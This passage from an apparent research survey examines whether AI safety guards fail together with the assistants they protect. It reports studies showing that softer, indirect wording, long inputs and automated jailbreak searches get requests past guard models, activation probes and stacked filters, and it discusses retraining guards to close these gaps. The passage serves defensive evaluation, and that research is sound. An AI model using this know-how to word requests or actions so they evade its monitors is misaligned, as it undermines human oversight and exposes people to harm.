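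As a rough check, Karne's results don't support the family explanation. Qwen3Guard and Qwen3-32B, the second assistant in that study, both belong to the Qwen3 family, and Alibaba used Qwen3-32B as the teacher when it corrected errors in the guard's training labels. Yet Qwen3Guard let through 62% of the requests that Qwen3-32B refused when they were blunt and answered when they were softer, compared with 71% of such requests for Gemma. The other three text guards also let through a smaller share with Qwen3-32B, but only by about three points. Two assistants are too few to rule out a family effect, especially since they answered different requests, but any such effect was too weak to appear in these results.

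The evidence for shared pretraining as a cause is therefore suggestive but not conclusive. Models from different companies make similar mistakes on exam questions, but it is unknown whether this explains why guards and assistants miss the same requests.

### Blunt wording as a sign of harm

A third explanation is that both models treat blunt wording as evidence of harm. If so, softening a request without changing what is requested should make the assistant more willing to answer and the guard less likely to flag it, which is what Karne found. The same pattern should also appear inside both networks, so Karne examined their activations.

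Karne averaged Gemma's activations for 100 harmful prompts and for 100 harmless ones, and took the difference between the averages. This difference is a direction in the space of possible activations, and how far a request lies along it gives a *harm reading*. The readings in the table use the standard deviation for ordinary harmless requests as the unit, with zero as their average. Karne built similar directions inside two guards. The units differ between models, so each row should be read on its own:

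| Model | Indirect, refused by Gemma | Indirect, answered | Blunt, refused | Blunt, answered (12 requests) | Reading exceeded by 1% of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.1 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 2.9 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

All three models had lower readings for indirect requests. Within each level of directness, the two guards also had lower readings for requests that Gemma answered than for those it refused, although neither guard had access to Gemma. Gemma refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one. Between those two versions, the reading fell by an average of 3.8 units in Gemma and 2.1 in Qwen3Guard.

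This explains why reading the assistant's activations didn't help. Latent Guard, one of the activation monitors in the study, flags a request if Gemma's harm reading is above 2.1. The average answered request is well below that threshold, so Latent Guard misses most of the requests that Gemma has misjudged. A monitor built this way can't be independent of the assistant, because its verdict depends on the assistant's own assessment.

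For text guards, the harm reading falls along with the flag rate, but this is only a correlation. Karne therefore tried changing the activations directly, a method called steering. For half of the requests, Karne calculated the average shift in Qwen3Guard's activations from the indirect version to the blunt one. Karne then took the indirect requests in the other half that Gemma had answered, and added some or all of this shift to the guard's activations as it processed them. This made the activations more like those for a blunt request without changing the text.

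| Size of push | Directness shift | Same, with the harm direction removed | Directness shift learned from harmless requests | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% flagged | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| One-fifth of the average shift | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| Half | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| Full | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

Half the shift raised the share of requests flagged from 26% to 91%. A random push of the same size had almost no effect, so the increase wasn't simply an effect of disturbing the guard. When Karne removed the part of the shift along the harm direction, the harm reading barely moved, but a half-sized push still raised the share flagged to 57%. The guard therefore seems to respond to bluntness in ways that the harm reading doesn't capture.

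The fourth column shows the results for a shift calculated from 450 harmless requests, which Karne rewrote at the same three levels of directness. Applying half of this shift took the guard to 70% and raised the harm reading about as much as the original shift did. Qwen3Guard therefore responds to bluntness partly as it does to harm, even when the subject is innocent.

The test shows that moving along this direction can change one guard's verdict, but not that bluntness alone caused the guard's ordinary misses. Karne's indirect versions are also longer than the blunt ones, with a median of 46 tokens against 32, and often use a fictional frame or a pretext. The average shift probably reflects all these differences, and so does the shift from the harmless requests, which went through the same rewriting. Karne also notes that removing one harm direction may leave information about harm elsewhere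 in the network.

It is plausible that Gemma answers more softly worded requests because its harm reading is lower, but Karne did not steer Gemma to test this. There is direct evidence that wording affects both the assistant and the guards, but only suggestive evidence that it does so through a similar internal signal.

Two models can learn to rely on the same cue without sharing training data or a base model. In most collections of harmful requests, people state the harm openly, so a model can get most of the labels right by looking for such statements. Two companies could collect different examples and still teach their models this shortcut. That would explain why all seven monitors in the study had the same weakness, whoever developed them.

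### Harmful words as a shortcut

Keywords are a simpler version of the same cue. Karne cites *Shortcut learning in safety* (Tasawong and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper on keyword bias in safeguards, for the finding that guards rely on keywords. Assistants show a similar weakness when they refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

Alibaba's method for generating training prompts shows how such a shortcut could arise. For each category of harm, the company chose keywords, such as "bomb", "TNT" and "black powder" for explosives, and told a language model to write prompts containing them. To keep the guard from relying on misleading cues, Alibaba paired unsafe prompts with similar safe ones, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". This pair teaches the guard to ignore "make", but the guard can still tell the two prompts apart by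 the word "bomb". A guard that had learned only to look for that word would miss a request that describes a bomb without naming it.

However, the released guards don't flag a prompt just because it contains alarming words. Karne tested them on the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain such words. Qwen3Guard flagged one (0.4%), and none of the released guards flagged more than 4%. After Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on the 450 harmful requests in their original wording, its false-positive rate rose to 13.7%. The harmless half of the training data contained no alarming words, so the guard could treat them as a sign of harm.

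These results fit together if a guard usually flags a request only when it contains alarming words and the rest of the sentence also suggests harm. It would then correctly pass the question about Python and wrongly pass a harmful request written in polite, indirect language. This is only one reading of the evidence, and tests of false alarms on harmless prompts can't show whether the guard and the assistant miss the same harmful requests.

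### Long inputs and other limits of small guards

Some misses may come from a weakness specific to the guard. Such a weakness lowers the guard's recall, but it makes the guard's errors coincide with the assistant's only if the assistant also tends to fail on the same inputs. Long inputs are the best-documented case. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 configurations of 13 guard models, two of which had both a strict and a loose setting. They surrounded short safe and unsafe texts from existing benchmarks with harmless Wikipedia passages.

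On average, the share of unsafe texts that the guards caught fell by 50 percentage points between total lengths of 256 and 32,768 words. The guards differed greatly:

| Guard | Recall at 256 words | At 4,096 words | At 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, version 3 | 78.1% | 36.9% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
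| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |

The last column, at 32,768 words, is somewhat unfair to several guards. That is much more text than fits in the context length of up to 8K that NVIDIA lists for its guard, and about 40% of WildGuard's outputs at that length were not usable verdicts. But the NVIDIA guard had already lost more than half its recall at 4,096 words, the length of a long report a user might ask an assistant to summarize.

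To test whether length itself was the problem, Chen and colleagues filled some inputs with repeated copies of the unsafe text instead of Wikipedia passages. Average recall fell from 85% to 68% with the repeated text, compared with 76% to 25% when the rest was harmless. The guards mostly failed because the harmful part had become a small fraction of the input. In the six guards whose internals the researchers examined, attention to the harmful part at the point of decision fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level.

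They also compared these six guards with their base models. The parts of the network that locate the harmful passage were largely the same in both, and fine-tuning had mainly made them stronger. A guard therefore inherits much of how it searches a long text from its base model. This is some indirect evidence for the base-model explanation, since an assistant from the same family might search in a similar way and miss the same passage.

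A guard that overlooks a harmful request in a long document lets it through, but an assistant that overlooks the request probably won't answer it. The danger is an assistant that understands the request but no longer refuses it. Chen and colleagues cite two attacks, many-shot jailbreaking and NINJA, that use long prompts to get past an assistant's safety training. A long prompt could therefore make both layers fail at once, for different reasons. Encoded text poses a similar risk if the assistant can decode a message that the guard can't. The *LongGuard* recall figures measure guards alone, so they don't show how often both layers fail together on long inputs.

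### Looking for shared failures in advance

Two layers can be tested on the same requests only if both exist. Without such a test, one can still list the conditions under which each method would fail and see where the lists overlap. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) does this for seven techniques intended to make advanced AI systems safe, using seven conditions that could make a technique fail. In some, the AI deceives its trainers or colludes with other systems. In others, capabilities advance too suddenly, or the technique costs more than developers are willing to pay.

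| Technique | How it works | Conditions that defeat it, of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Another model rates them, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
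| Representation engineering | Developers find and adjust concepts inside the network | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides a task among weaker models, and their combined work trains a stronger one | 2 |

The three techniques that are easiest to add to current models fail under almost all the same conditions. Dung and Mai attribute this to the fact that all three build on the standard training process and rely on judging an answer being easier than producing one. They conclude that a technique that fails under unusual conditions can be more valuable than a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

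Dung and Mai based these ratings on argument rather than experiment, and they call their analysis exploratory. It also excludes monitoring, and therefore guard models. Their reasoning still partly applies to guards, because most come from the same process of pretraining and fine-tuning, and someone has to recognize harm to label the training examples.

Karne's activation monitors show why such an analysis needs testing. On the indirect requests that Gemma answered, the monitors that read its activations did worse than most of the text guards. Yet Dung and Mai rate representation engineering as failing under different conditions from most other techniques, which might encourage a developer to pair a text-based safeguard with one that works on activations. Their rating may well be right for the problems it concerns, such as deception by advanced systems.

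## Joint failures and false refusals in assembled stacks

Multiplying miss rates also assumes that layers err independently, that each layer behaves in the stack as it did alone, and that users don't adapt. Two studies from 2026 tested these three assumptions. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a stack of seven safeguards. The guard model provided nearly all the protection against their main attack and very little against another, and the full stack refused 83% of harmless prompts. Yang studied filters for AI agents with no attacker involved. When two language models judged the same actions, the number that both missed was almost five times what multiplying their miss rates predicts. When a language model was paired with written rules, the number was close to the prediction.

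### Seven safeguards, one at a time

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards on two open assistants from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. They took 100 harmful goals from JailbreakBench, a public test set that also has 100 matching harmless prompts. For each goal, an automated attack searched for a prompt that would get a harmful answer. The researchers searched separately against each safeguard and ran each search three times, for 300 attempts per safeguard. They later did the same with a second attack. Language models graded the answers.

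These are the results for Vicuna. The last column includes the 8% of harmless prompts that Vicuna refuses by itself:

| Safeguard | What it does | Success of main attack | Success of second attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks text with unusual tokens | 74% | 24% | 8% |
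| Early-layer probe | Reads the assistant's activations | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads the assistant's activations | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds text that inclines the assistant to refuse | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Sends altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the answers | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | Reads the prompt and the response | 3% | 19% | 26% |

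Llama Guard 3, the 8-billion-parameter guard, was the only safeguard that substantially reduced the main attack's success rate. The perturbation aggregator reduced it slightly, and the other five safeguards left it about where it was with no safeguard.

Grading errors are too small to explain a gap between 3% and 74%. One of the researchers labelled 618 answers by hand, most of them chosen because the automated grader had given conflicting verdicts or none. The researcher found more harmful answers than the grader had, but substituting the human labels raised the success rates by at most six percentage points.

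### Reaching the same goals

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured joint failure in three ways: whether the attack achieved the same goals against two safeguards, whether the same prompt got past both, and whether an attack succeeded against the whole stack. The third measure is what matters to a developer who has installed the stack.

They first calculated φ, the correlation between two safeguards' failures across goals, for each pair of safeguards. A safeguard fails on a goal only if the assistant ends up giving a harmful answer, so these records also reflect Vicuna's own refusals. Among the 15 pairs that exclude the guard, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Since φ is zero for independent errors, these values look like strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

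But the researchers also attacked the unprotected Vicuna three times. Some goals were easy in every run and others were hard in every run, so the results of any two runs were correlated, with an average φ of 0.62. Five of the 15 pairs of safeguards had a higher φ, but by at most 0.026, and the three estimates behind the average differed from one another by as much as 0.094. So no pair of safeguards had noticeably more correlated failures than two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model.

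The safeguards are still not independent, since a φ of around 0.6 is far from zero. A developer who multiplied these failure rates would greatly underestimate how often the safeguards fail together. But the comparison removes the reason to attribute the correlation to the particular pairing, such as two filters that look for the same thing.

Most of the association came from differences in difficulty between goals, and the researchers estimated how much in two ways. They first adjusted for how often the attack achieved each goal against unprotected Vicuna. This lowered the average φ from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of the association. They then fitted a statistical model in which each goal has a hidden level of difficulty and the safeguards have nothing else in common. That model implies an average φ of 0.487, or 83% of the observed figure. The share varies, though, and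 the first method gives 34% for Llama-2 and 48% for Vicuna under the second attack.

These results fit Eckhardt and Lee's proof that variation in difficulty is enough to make errors coincide. They are weaker evidence about safeguards that work, because five of the six safeguards in these pairs hardly affected the attack. Attacking Vicuna behind a filter that blocks nothing is much the same as attacking Vicuna alone, so such filters should have a φ near 0.62 with each other, however similar or different their designs are.

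The guard worked, but it failed so rarely that its correlations with the other safeguards are hard to interpret. Its φ with them ranged from 0.01 to 0.11, but these low values don't establish near-independence. The guard's failure rate was 3% and the likelihood filter's was 72%, and at those rates φ cannot go much above 0.11. The pair reached that ceiling because nearly every goal that got past the guard also got past the filter. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method is informative only about weak safeguards.

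*Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the study, reported similar correlations but interpreted them differently. φ ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 for the same 15 pairs. The researchers compared these values with zero and concluded that independence failed wherever they could test it. They suggested that safeguards fail together because they all surround the same assistant. But they had run each attack only once and had no repeated runs against the unprotected assistant for comparison. Some searches had also used the same sequence of random numbers, so two safeguards that blocked nothing could produce identical searches and appear to share a weakness. The newer version corrects this and no longer treats the shared assistant as an established cause.

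Three runs is a small sample. After two runs on Vicuna, no pair was above the unprotected level, but after the third, five were. On Llama-2, the attack reached only about 15 goals in 100 without any safeguard, and the three estimates of the unprotected φ (0.50, 0.24 and 0.17) vary too much to serve as a baseline.

### Missing the same prompts

For the second measurement, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from all their searches against Vicuna in one of the three runs and sent every prompt to every safeguard. The guard blocked 786 of them. The middle-layer probe blocked 30, the token-anomaly filter blocked 7, and the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none.

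The last two filters had a φ of exactly 1 with each other because neither had done anything, so both returned Vicuna's own answer to all 800 prompts. Without that context, the φ could be mistaken for evidence that the two filters share every weakness. The researchers recommend also recording what the assistant does with no safeguard, because a filter that never fires will correlate perfectly with that record.

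This check also reveals filters that block prompts without adding much protection. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but nearly all of them would have failed anyway, so its results had a φ of 0.965 with those of the unprotected assistant. Karne objected to ordinary recall figures for this reason. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts on Llama-2, but more of them would have succeeded.

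The guard passes the test easily on Vicuna. Vicuna gave harmful answers to about 588 of the 800 prompts without protection and about 11 with the guard in place. The guard's recall on the prompts that Vicuna would have answered was therefore 98%, the same as its recall on all 800. The first premise held here, but this was an easy case because Vicuna answered almost three-quarters of the prompts, much like the small Qwen model that Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested.

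### Two judges, or a judge and a set of rules

Yang gives a better view of layers that mostly work. The study concerns filters that developers put in front of an AI agent's actions, because an agent can do damage with a single command, such as one that deletes a company's database. Yang had 1,119 labeled actions, of which 560 were harmful enough to block. One filter was a set of 174 written rules, each matching a pattern in the action's text. The other four were general-purpose language models acting as judges, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic.

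The table shows how many of the 560 harmful actions got past each filter and each pair, counting a referral to a human as a catch:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Joint misses predicted by multiplying | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 59 and 59 | 6 | 29 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 59 and 95 | 10 | 43 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 59 and 95 | 10 | 49 |
| Rules and Haiku | 75 and 59 | 8 | 9 |
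| Rules and Opus | 75 and 59 | 8 | 7 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 75 and 95 | 13 | 10 |

Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. Opus caught 89% of all harmful actions but only 51% of those Haiku had missed. The rules were less accurate than Opus overall but caught 88% of the actions Opus had missed.

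A judge from another company did not help much. Yang tested a DeepSeek model on two of the three sets of actions, and it overlapped with the OpenAI and Anthropic judges about as much as the Anthropic judges overlapped with one another. On Yang's scale, where two independent filters count as two layers, pairs of judges scored between 1.2 and 1.4 when referrals counted as misses. The rules paired with a judge scored between 1.9 and 2.1.

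As with the jailbreaks, it is hard to say how much of the judges' overlap comes from difficulty. Yang measured an action's difficulty by how many of the other filters missed it. Difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which filters the measure included and how referrals were counted. The rest could reflect a shared weakness or a poor measure of difficulty.

An assistant and a guard are both language models, so they probably resemble a pair of judges more than a judge and a set of rules. This is only an inference, because Yang's judges were all general-purpose chat models, not classifiers fine-tuned for safety.

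### Why the rules and the judges may not be independent

The results for the rules look like independence, but Yang does not claim it. With only 7 to 10 joint misses, it is difficult to rule out a correlation large enough to matter.

Yang tried to do so with the odds ratio, which compares the odds that the rules miss an action when the judge has missed it with the odds when the judge has caught it. Independent filters have an odds ratio of 1. Before collecting the new verdicts, Yang decided that anything between 0.5 and 2 would count as near enough. The 90% intervals were:

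| Rules paired with | Odds ratio, 90% interval |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.31 to 10.02 |
| Haiku | 0.56 to 2.32 |
| Opus | 0.37 to 1.79 |
| Sonnet | 0.36 to 1.35 |

None of these intervals lies entirely between 0.5 and 2. For three of the four pairs, there were so few data that the test would have failed even with an estimate of exactly 1. Yang had also planned an easier test, which required only that φ be below 0.30, the lowest correlation in the earlier version of the jailbreak study. All four pairs passed, but Yang discarded the test because it also passed a pair of judges with an odds ratio of 8.5, which clearly do not fail independently.

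Another reason for caution is that Yang's own project produced both the rules and all three sets of actions. The rules missed about 6% of the harmful actions in two of the sets, but the project had tuned the rules on one of these and had added rules whenever the other exposed a gap. On the third set, which covers cloud accounts, software deployment and similar subjects, the rules missed 46 of 87 harmful actions, or 53%. They had no patterns for most of what was in that set. Written rules cover only what their writers anticipated, so they can miss harmful actions in an unfamiliar subject even without an attacker.

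At that miss rate, even full independence helps little. On the unfamiliar set, the rules combined with a judge no longer did reliably better than two judges.

Yang also tested an additional pack of rules for cloud services. It lowered the rules' miss rate on the 560 harmful actions from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals as misses. But it caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges, and on the unfamiliar set, all four judges had already caught every additional action it caught. A developer who looked only at the miss rate would therefore overestimate how much harm the pack would prevent when added to these judges.

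The rules and the judges appeared less independent on actions collected by another team. Yang ran the rules and three judges on 558 risky commands. The rules missed 431, and the judges each missed between 336 and 407. The overlap between the rules' misses and each judge's was about halfway between the level expected under independence and the maximum possible. Most of this overlap tracked the difficulty of the commands. The rules seem to complement the judges best on the kind of action the rules were written for.

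Because independent filters respond to different things, they also raise different false alarms, which add up when the filters are combined. On 246 harmless actions, the rules and the DeepSeek judge each flagged 17, with 6 in common, so together they would flag 28, or 11%. The other four judges each shared at most one false alarm with the rules, so combining the rules with any one of them would add almost all of the rules' false alarms to that judge's own.

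### Attacking the whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the third premise, that each layer behaves in the stack as it did alone, by attacking assembled stacks and comparing the results with an estimate from the separate tests. The estimate counts a goal as reachable only if the attack had reached it against every member separately. It therefore already allows for overlap between the members, unlike an estimate that multiplies their separate rates.

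| Protection around Vicuna | Attack success, estimated | Attack success, actual | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | | 3% | 26% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard | 47% | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 83% |

Multiplying the six success rates would have given about 14%, which is too low partly because it counts Vicuna's own refusals six times. The overlap estimate of 47% was much closer but still too low. Llama-2 showed the same pattern, with the six safeguards letting through 6.3% of attacks instead of the expected 1.3%. The researchers also attacked four stacks of two safeguards each, none of which included the guard. Each stack did 7 to 9 percentage points worse than its estimate and no better than its stronger safeguard alone.

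Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these gaps to interactions between the layers. Another explanation for at least part of them is that a search sometimes fails by bad luck. Two attacks on the unprotected Vicuna each succeed on 74% of goals, and their successes have a φ of 0.62, so both succeed on about 67%. Counting only the goals on which both succeed therefore gives seven points of apparent protection with no safeguard in place, which is roughly the size of the gap for the pairs. With six separate searches, it is more likely that at least one fails by bad luck and makes a goal look unreachable.

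The earlier version of the study is another reason not to rely on the size or direction of this gap. In that version, Alotaibi and colleagues estimated that 19% of attacks would get past the six safeguards, but none did when they attacked the stack directly. The two versions used different calibration data for the filters, and the newer one repeated each search. In both, the separate tests predicted the stack's strength poorly, so a developer has to attack the assembled system to measure it.

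The false refusals are much clearer evidence against the third premise. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. The result was identical in all three runs, and luck in the search can't explain it because nobody searched for these prompts.

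If the members had refused independently, together they would have refused 81% of the harmless prompts. They tended to refuse the same ones, so together they refused only 60%, but the assembled stack refused more than 81%. On a separate sample of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, the members together refused 90% and the stack refused all but two.

The safeguards that change what the assistant reads explain the effect. The refusal-priming prompt adds text to the conversation, and the perturbation aggregator replaces the prompt with altered copies. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, the two together caused refusals that neither caused alone, and the probes then read activations that the other safeguards had already altered. A developer who adds only a guard, which alters no text, has no particular reason to expect the effect.

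The choice of threshold was another problem. The researchers had set the middle-layer probe to flag about 1% of ordinary instructions, but it flagged 26% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts. Those prompts are designed to resemble harmful ones, so neither that figure nor the full stack's 83% refusal rate predicts how often harmless requests would be blocked in everyday traffic. The results can still be used to compare stacks. Moving from the guard alone to all seven safeguards raised refusals of the harmless prompts from 26% to 83%, while successful attacks fell from 9 in 300 to 7 in 300, a difference well within chance.

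There was nothing to compare for Llama-2. It refused half of the 100 harmless JailbreakBench prompts without any safeguard and all of them with the full stack.

### Changing the attack

The results of the second attack, which tests the premise that users don't adapt, suggest that the guard isn't the only safeguard worth having. The attack succeeded on 22% of goals against the unprotected Vicuna and on 19% with the guard in place, a difference small enough to be chance. By contrast, the guard cut the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%.

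The number of prompts tried can't explain why the guard did worse against the second attack. The main attack tried a median of 720 prompts per goal and the second only 24, which is presumably why the second did so much worse against Vicuna without the guard. Yet the second attack got past the guard in 58 of 300 attempts, compared with 9 for the main attack. If each run is counted separately, the second attack alone got past the guard on 55 goals, and the main attack alone on 6.

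The 19% and the 22% come from separate searches. The search against the guard looked for prompts that could get past it, and found them for nearly as many goals as the search against the unprotected assistant. The guard might well block most of the prompts that succeeded against the unprotected assistant, so the two figures do not mean that it passed 19 of every 22 dangerous prompts. The 19% is more relevant to a developer worried about determined attackers, but it gives little information about people who send one request and give up if the assistant refuses.

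The safeguards also ranked differently under the second attack. The refusal-priming prompt had no effect on the main attack but cut the second attack's success rate from 22% to 7%. A developer who tested only the main attack would have kept the guard and discarded the priming prompt. One who tested only the second attack might have done the reverse, at least before learning that the priming prompt makes the assistant refuse 39% of harmless prompts.

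Other filters' results varied even more. The likelihood filter blocked all 100 prompts from an older kind of attack and none of the 100 from the main one. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 plain harmful requests, but none after the main attack had reworded them. A miss rate measured against one attack therefore can't be multiplied by a miss rate measured against another. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a figure for a stack is meaningful only alongside the attack and the assistant used to measure it.

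Yang's results are limited in the same way because they come from fixed sets of actions that nobody had adapted to the filters. Yang warns against treating a value near two layers as protection from an attacker who aims for the actions that every layer misses.

### Jailbreak prompts and indirect requests

Llama Guard 3 blocked 786 of 800 attack prompts in this study, but it flagged only 15% of Karne's indirectly worded requests and 4% of those that Gemma answered. Both studies used the 8-billion-parameter version, so a difference between models doesn't explain the gap. The remaining possible explanations are how the researchers set up the guard and what text they gave it.

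The settings differed, with Alotaibi and Ahmed using the guard's own verdict of safe or unsafe and Karne using a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations. The guard's own verdict appears to produce more false alarms. It raised refusals of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts from 8% to 26%, whereas at Karne's threshold the guard flagged 1.6% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest. The prompts differ, so these figures only suggest the direction. But the setting can't be the main reason, because the guard still missed most of the requests that softer wording got past Gemma when Karne loosened the threshold to 10%.

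Alotaibi and Ahmed also let the guard read responses, which Karne did not, but that doesn't explain the guard's success either. It blocked 98 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form, although the unprotected Vicuna gave harmful answers to only about 7 of them, so in most cases the guard must have reacted to the request.

The two studies nearly agree on plain requests. The guard caught 98% of the JailbreakBench requests and 94% of Karne's blunt ones, despite the different settings. The results differ only when the requests are reworded, and the two studies reworded them in different ways. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that the guard identified prompts from their main attack as attempted jailbreaks but treated prompts from the second attack as harmless. Karne's indirect requests avoid harmful vocabulary, so they resemble the second attack much more than the main one.

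Karne has evidence for this from another guard, Qwen3Guard. With its threshold again set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught an average of 68% of the harmful prompts in three collections made up largely of jailbreaks, but only 8% of harmful requests reworded to sound persuasive. The same guard at the same setting can therefore look good or nearly useless depending on the style of the requests.

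The same styles also affect whether assistants refuse. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested 15 assistants on harmful and harmless requests reworded in several ways, and scored the same requests with Llama Guard 3. Among requests that had the same harm label and were refused by the same number of other assistants, the odds that a given assistant would refuse were about 1.9 times as high when the guard's score was one standard deviation higher. The guard has no access to the assistant, so the link has to come from something in the requests that affects both.

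This would explain how the guard could be an excellent second check on Vicuna under the main attack but a poor one on Gemma for indirect requests. The main attack produced prompts that Vicuna answered but the guard still flagged. Indirect wording makes both the assistant and the guard less likely to treat a request as harmful. A developer would need to know which kind of request is more common among those the assistant wrongly answers, but neither study drew its harmful requests from real traffic.

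## Ways to make the second check less dependent on the first

A guard adds little if it relies on the same signs of harm as the assistant. Developers can retrain it to depend less on wording, or let it read more than the request. After retraining, one guard caught 89% of the indirect harmful requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%. It raised few extra false alarms on ordinary messages but many more on harmless questions that contain alarming words. Anthropic's system of January 2026 reads the request, the answer and the assistant's activations. It refuses about one request in 2,000, and paid attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, but it covers only weapons of mass destruction. Developers can also use written rules if they can list the harmful actions in advance. In Yang's tests, written rules complemented language-model judges.

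### Training a guard on several wordings of each request

If a guard relies on blunt wording to detect harm, a developer can also train it on softer wordings of harmful requests, labeled unsafe. Karne did this with Qwen3Guard, training on 450 of the 647 harmful requests and testing on the other 197. Karne then reset each retrained copy's threshold to flag 1% of the 10,000 WildChat messages, so that no copy could raise its recall just by flagging more of everything.

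Gemma answered 105 of the test requests when they were worded indirectly. The table gives recall on those 105, and false-positive rates on harmless WildChat messages reworded indirectly and on the harmless XSTest questions that contain alarming words. The last column gives average recall on 24 sets of harmful requests from other sources, most of them reworded, translated or encoded versions of the SORRY-Bench requests.

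| Added training data | Answered indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect messages flagged | XSTest questions flagged | Recall on 24 other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Same, plus OR-Bench prompts | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Harmful requests, three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
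| Same, plus OR-Bench prompts | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, three wordings, with extra measures for alarming words | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training on all three wordings almost eliminated the misses, but the guard began to flag a sixth of harmless messages in indirect wording. Every indirect text in its training data was labeled "unsafe", so the guard treated indirect wording as a sign of harm. Karne then replaced the ordinary harmless messages in the training data with 450 that a language model had rewritten in the same three wordings. False alarms on indirect text fell to 1.1%, while recall fell only to 89%.

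A more common remedy for false alarms is to add hard negatives, which are harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. Adding hard negatives from OR-Bench cut recall to 4% in one copy of the guard, apparently because it learned that indirect wording is safe. Its training data had few counterexamples, since 633 of the 647 harmful requests state their aim directly or bluntly in their original wording.

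When the training data also included indirect harmful requests, adding the OR-Bench prompts lowered average recall on the other 24 sets from 55% back to its starting level of 44%. On the sets that reword requests to sound persuasive, it fell from 36% to 4%. Recall on Karne's own test was 91%, so a developer who tested only on Karne's rewordings would have missed these drops.

Harmless questions with alarming words remained a problem. The original guard flagged one of the 250 XSTest questions, and the copy trained on both harmful and harmless rewordings flagged about 24. Karne added 450 safe requests that contain such words, again at three levels of directness, and a penalty for moving the guard's scores on harmless text away from their original values. Together these changes halved the false alarms to about 12, but recall on persuasive rewordings dropped from 36% to 23%. Without the penalty,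 using 1,500 such requests instead of 450 made no difference. The assistant may refuse some of the XSTest questions anyway, in which case the guard's extra flags don't affect users.

The same training had a similar effect on Llama Guard 3. Its recall on the 105 requests rose from 5% to 90%, but it then flagged 30% of the harmless XSTest questions. The extra measures reduced that to 13%, which is still more than most developers would accept.

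The main objection to these results is that the same language model, following the same instructions, wrote the indirect versions for both training and testing, so the retrained guard may have partly learned to recognize that model's style. The 24 other sets are a fairer test, and the gain on them is modest. The retrained guard caught 55% of the requests in those sets. The original guard caught 53% when its threshold was loosened to flag 2% of WildChat messages instead of 1%, and it flagged only 1.6% of the XSTest questions. But on Karne's indirect requests, the original guard caught only 68% even when it flagged 10% of WildChat messages. Retraining is therefore far better than a looser threshold for the wording style in the training data, but not clearly better for other styles.

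There is some evidence that retraining made the guard less dependent on whatever leads Gemma to refuse. In the original Qwen3Guard, the internal harm reading for indirect requests was 0.72 standard deviations lower when Gemma answered them than when it refused. In the copy trained on harmful and harmless rewordings, the gap was 0.12. However, 450 of the 647 requests measured were in the training data.

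### Reading the request and the answer together

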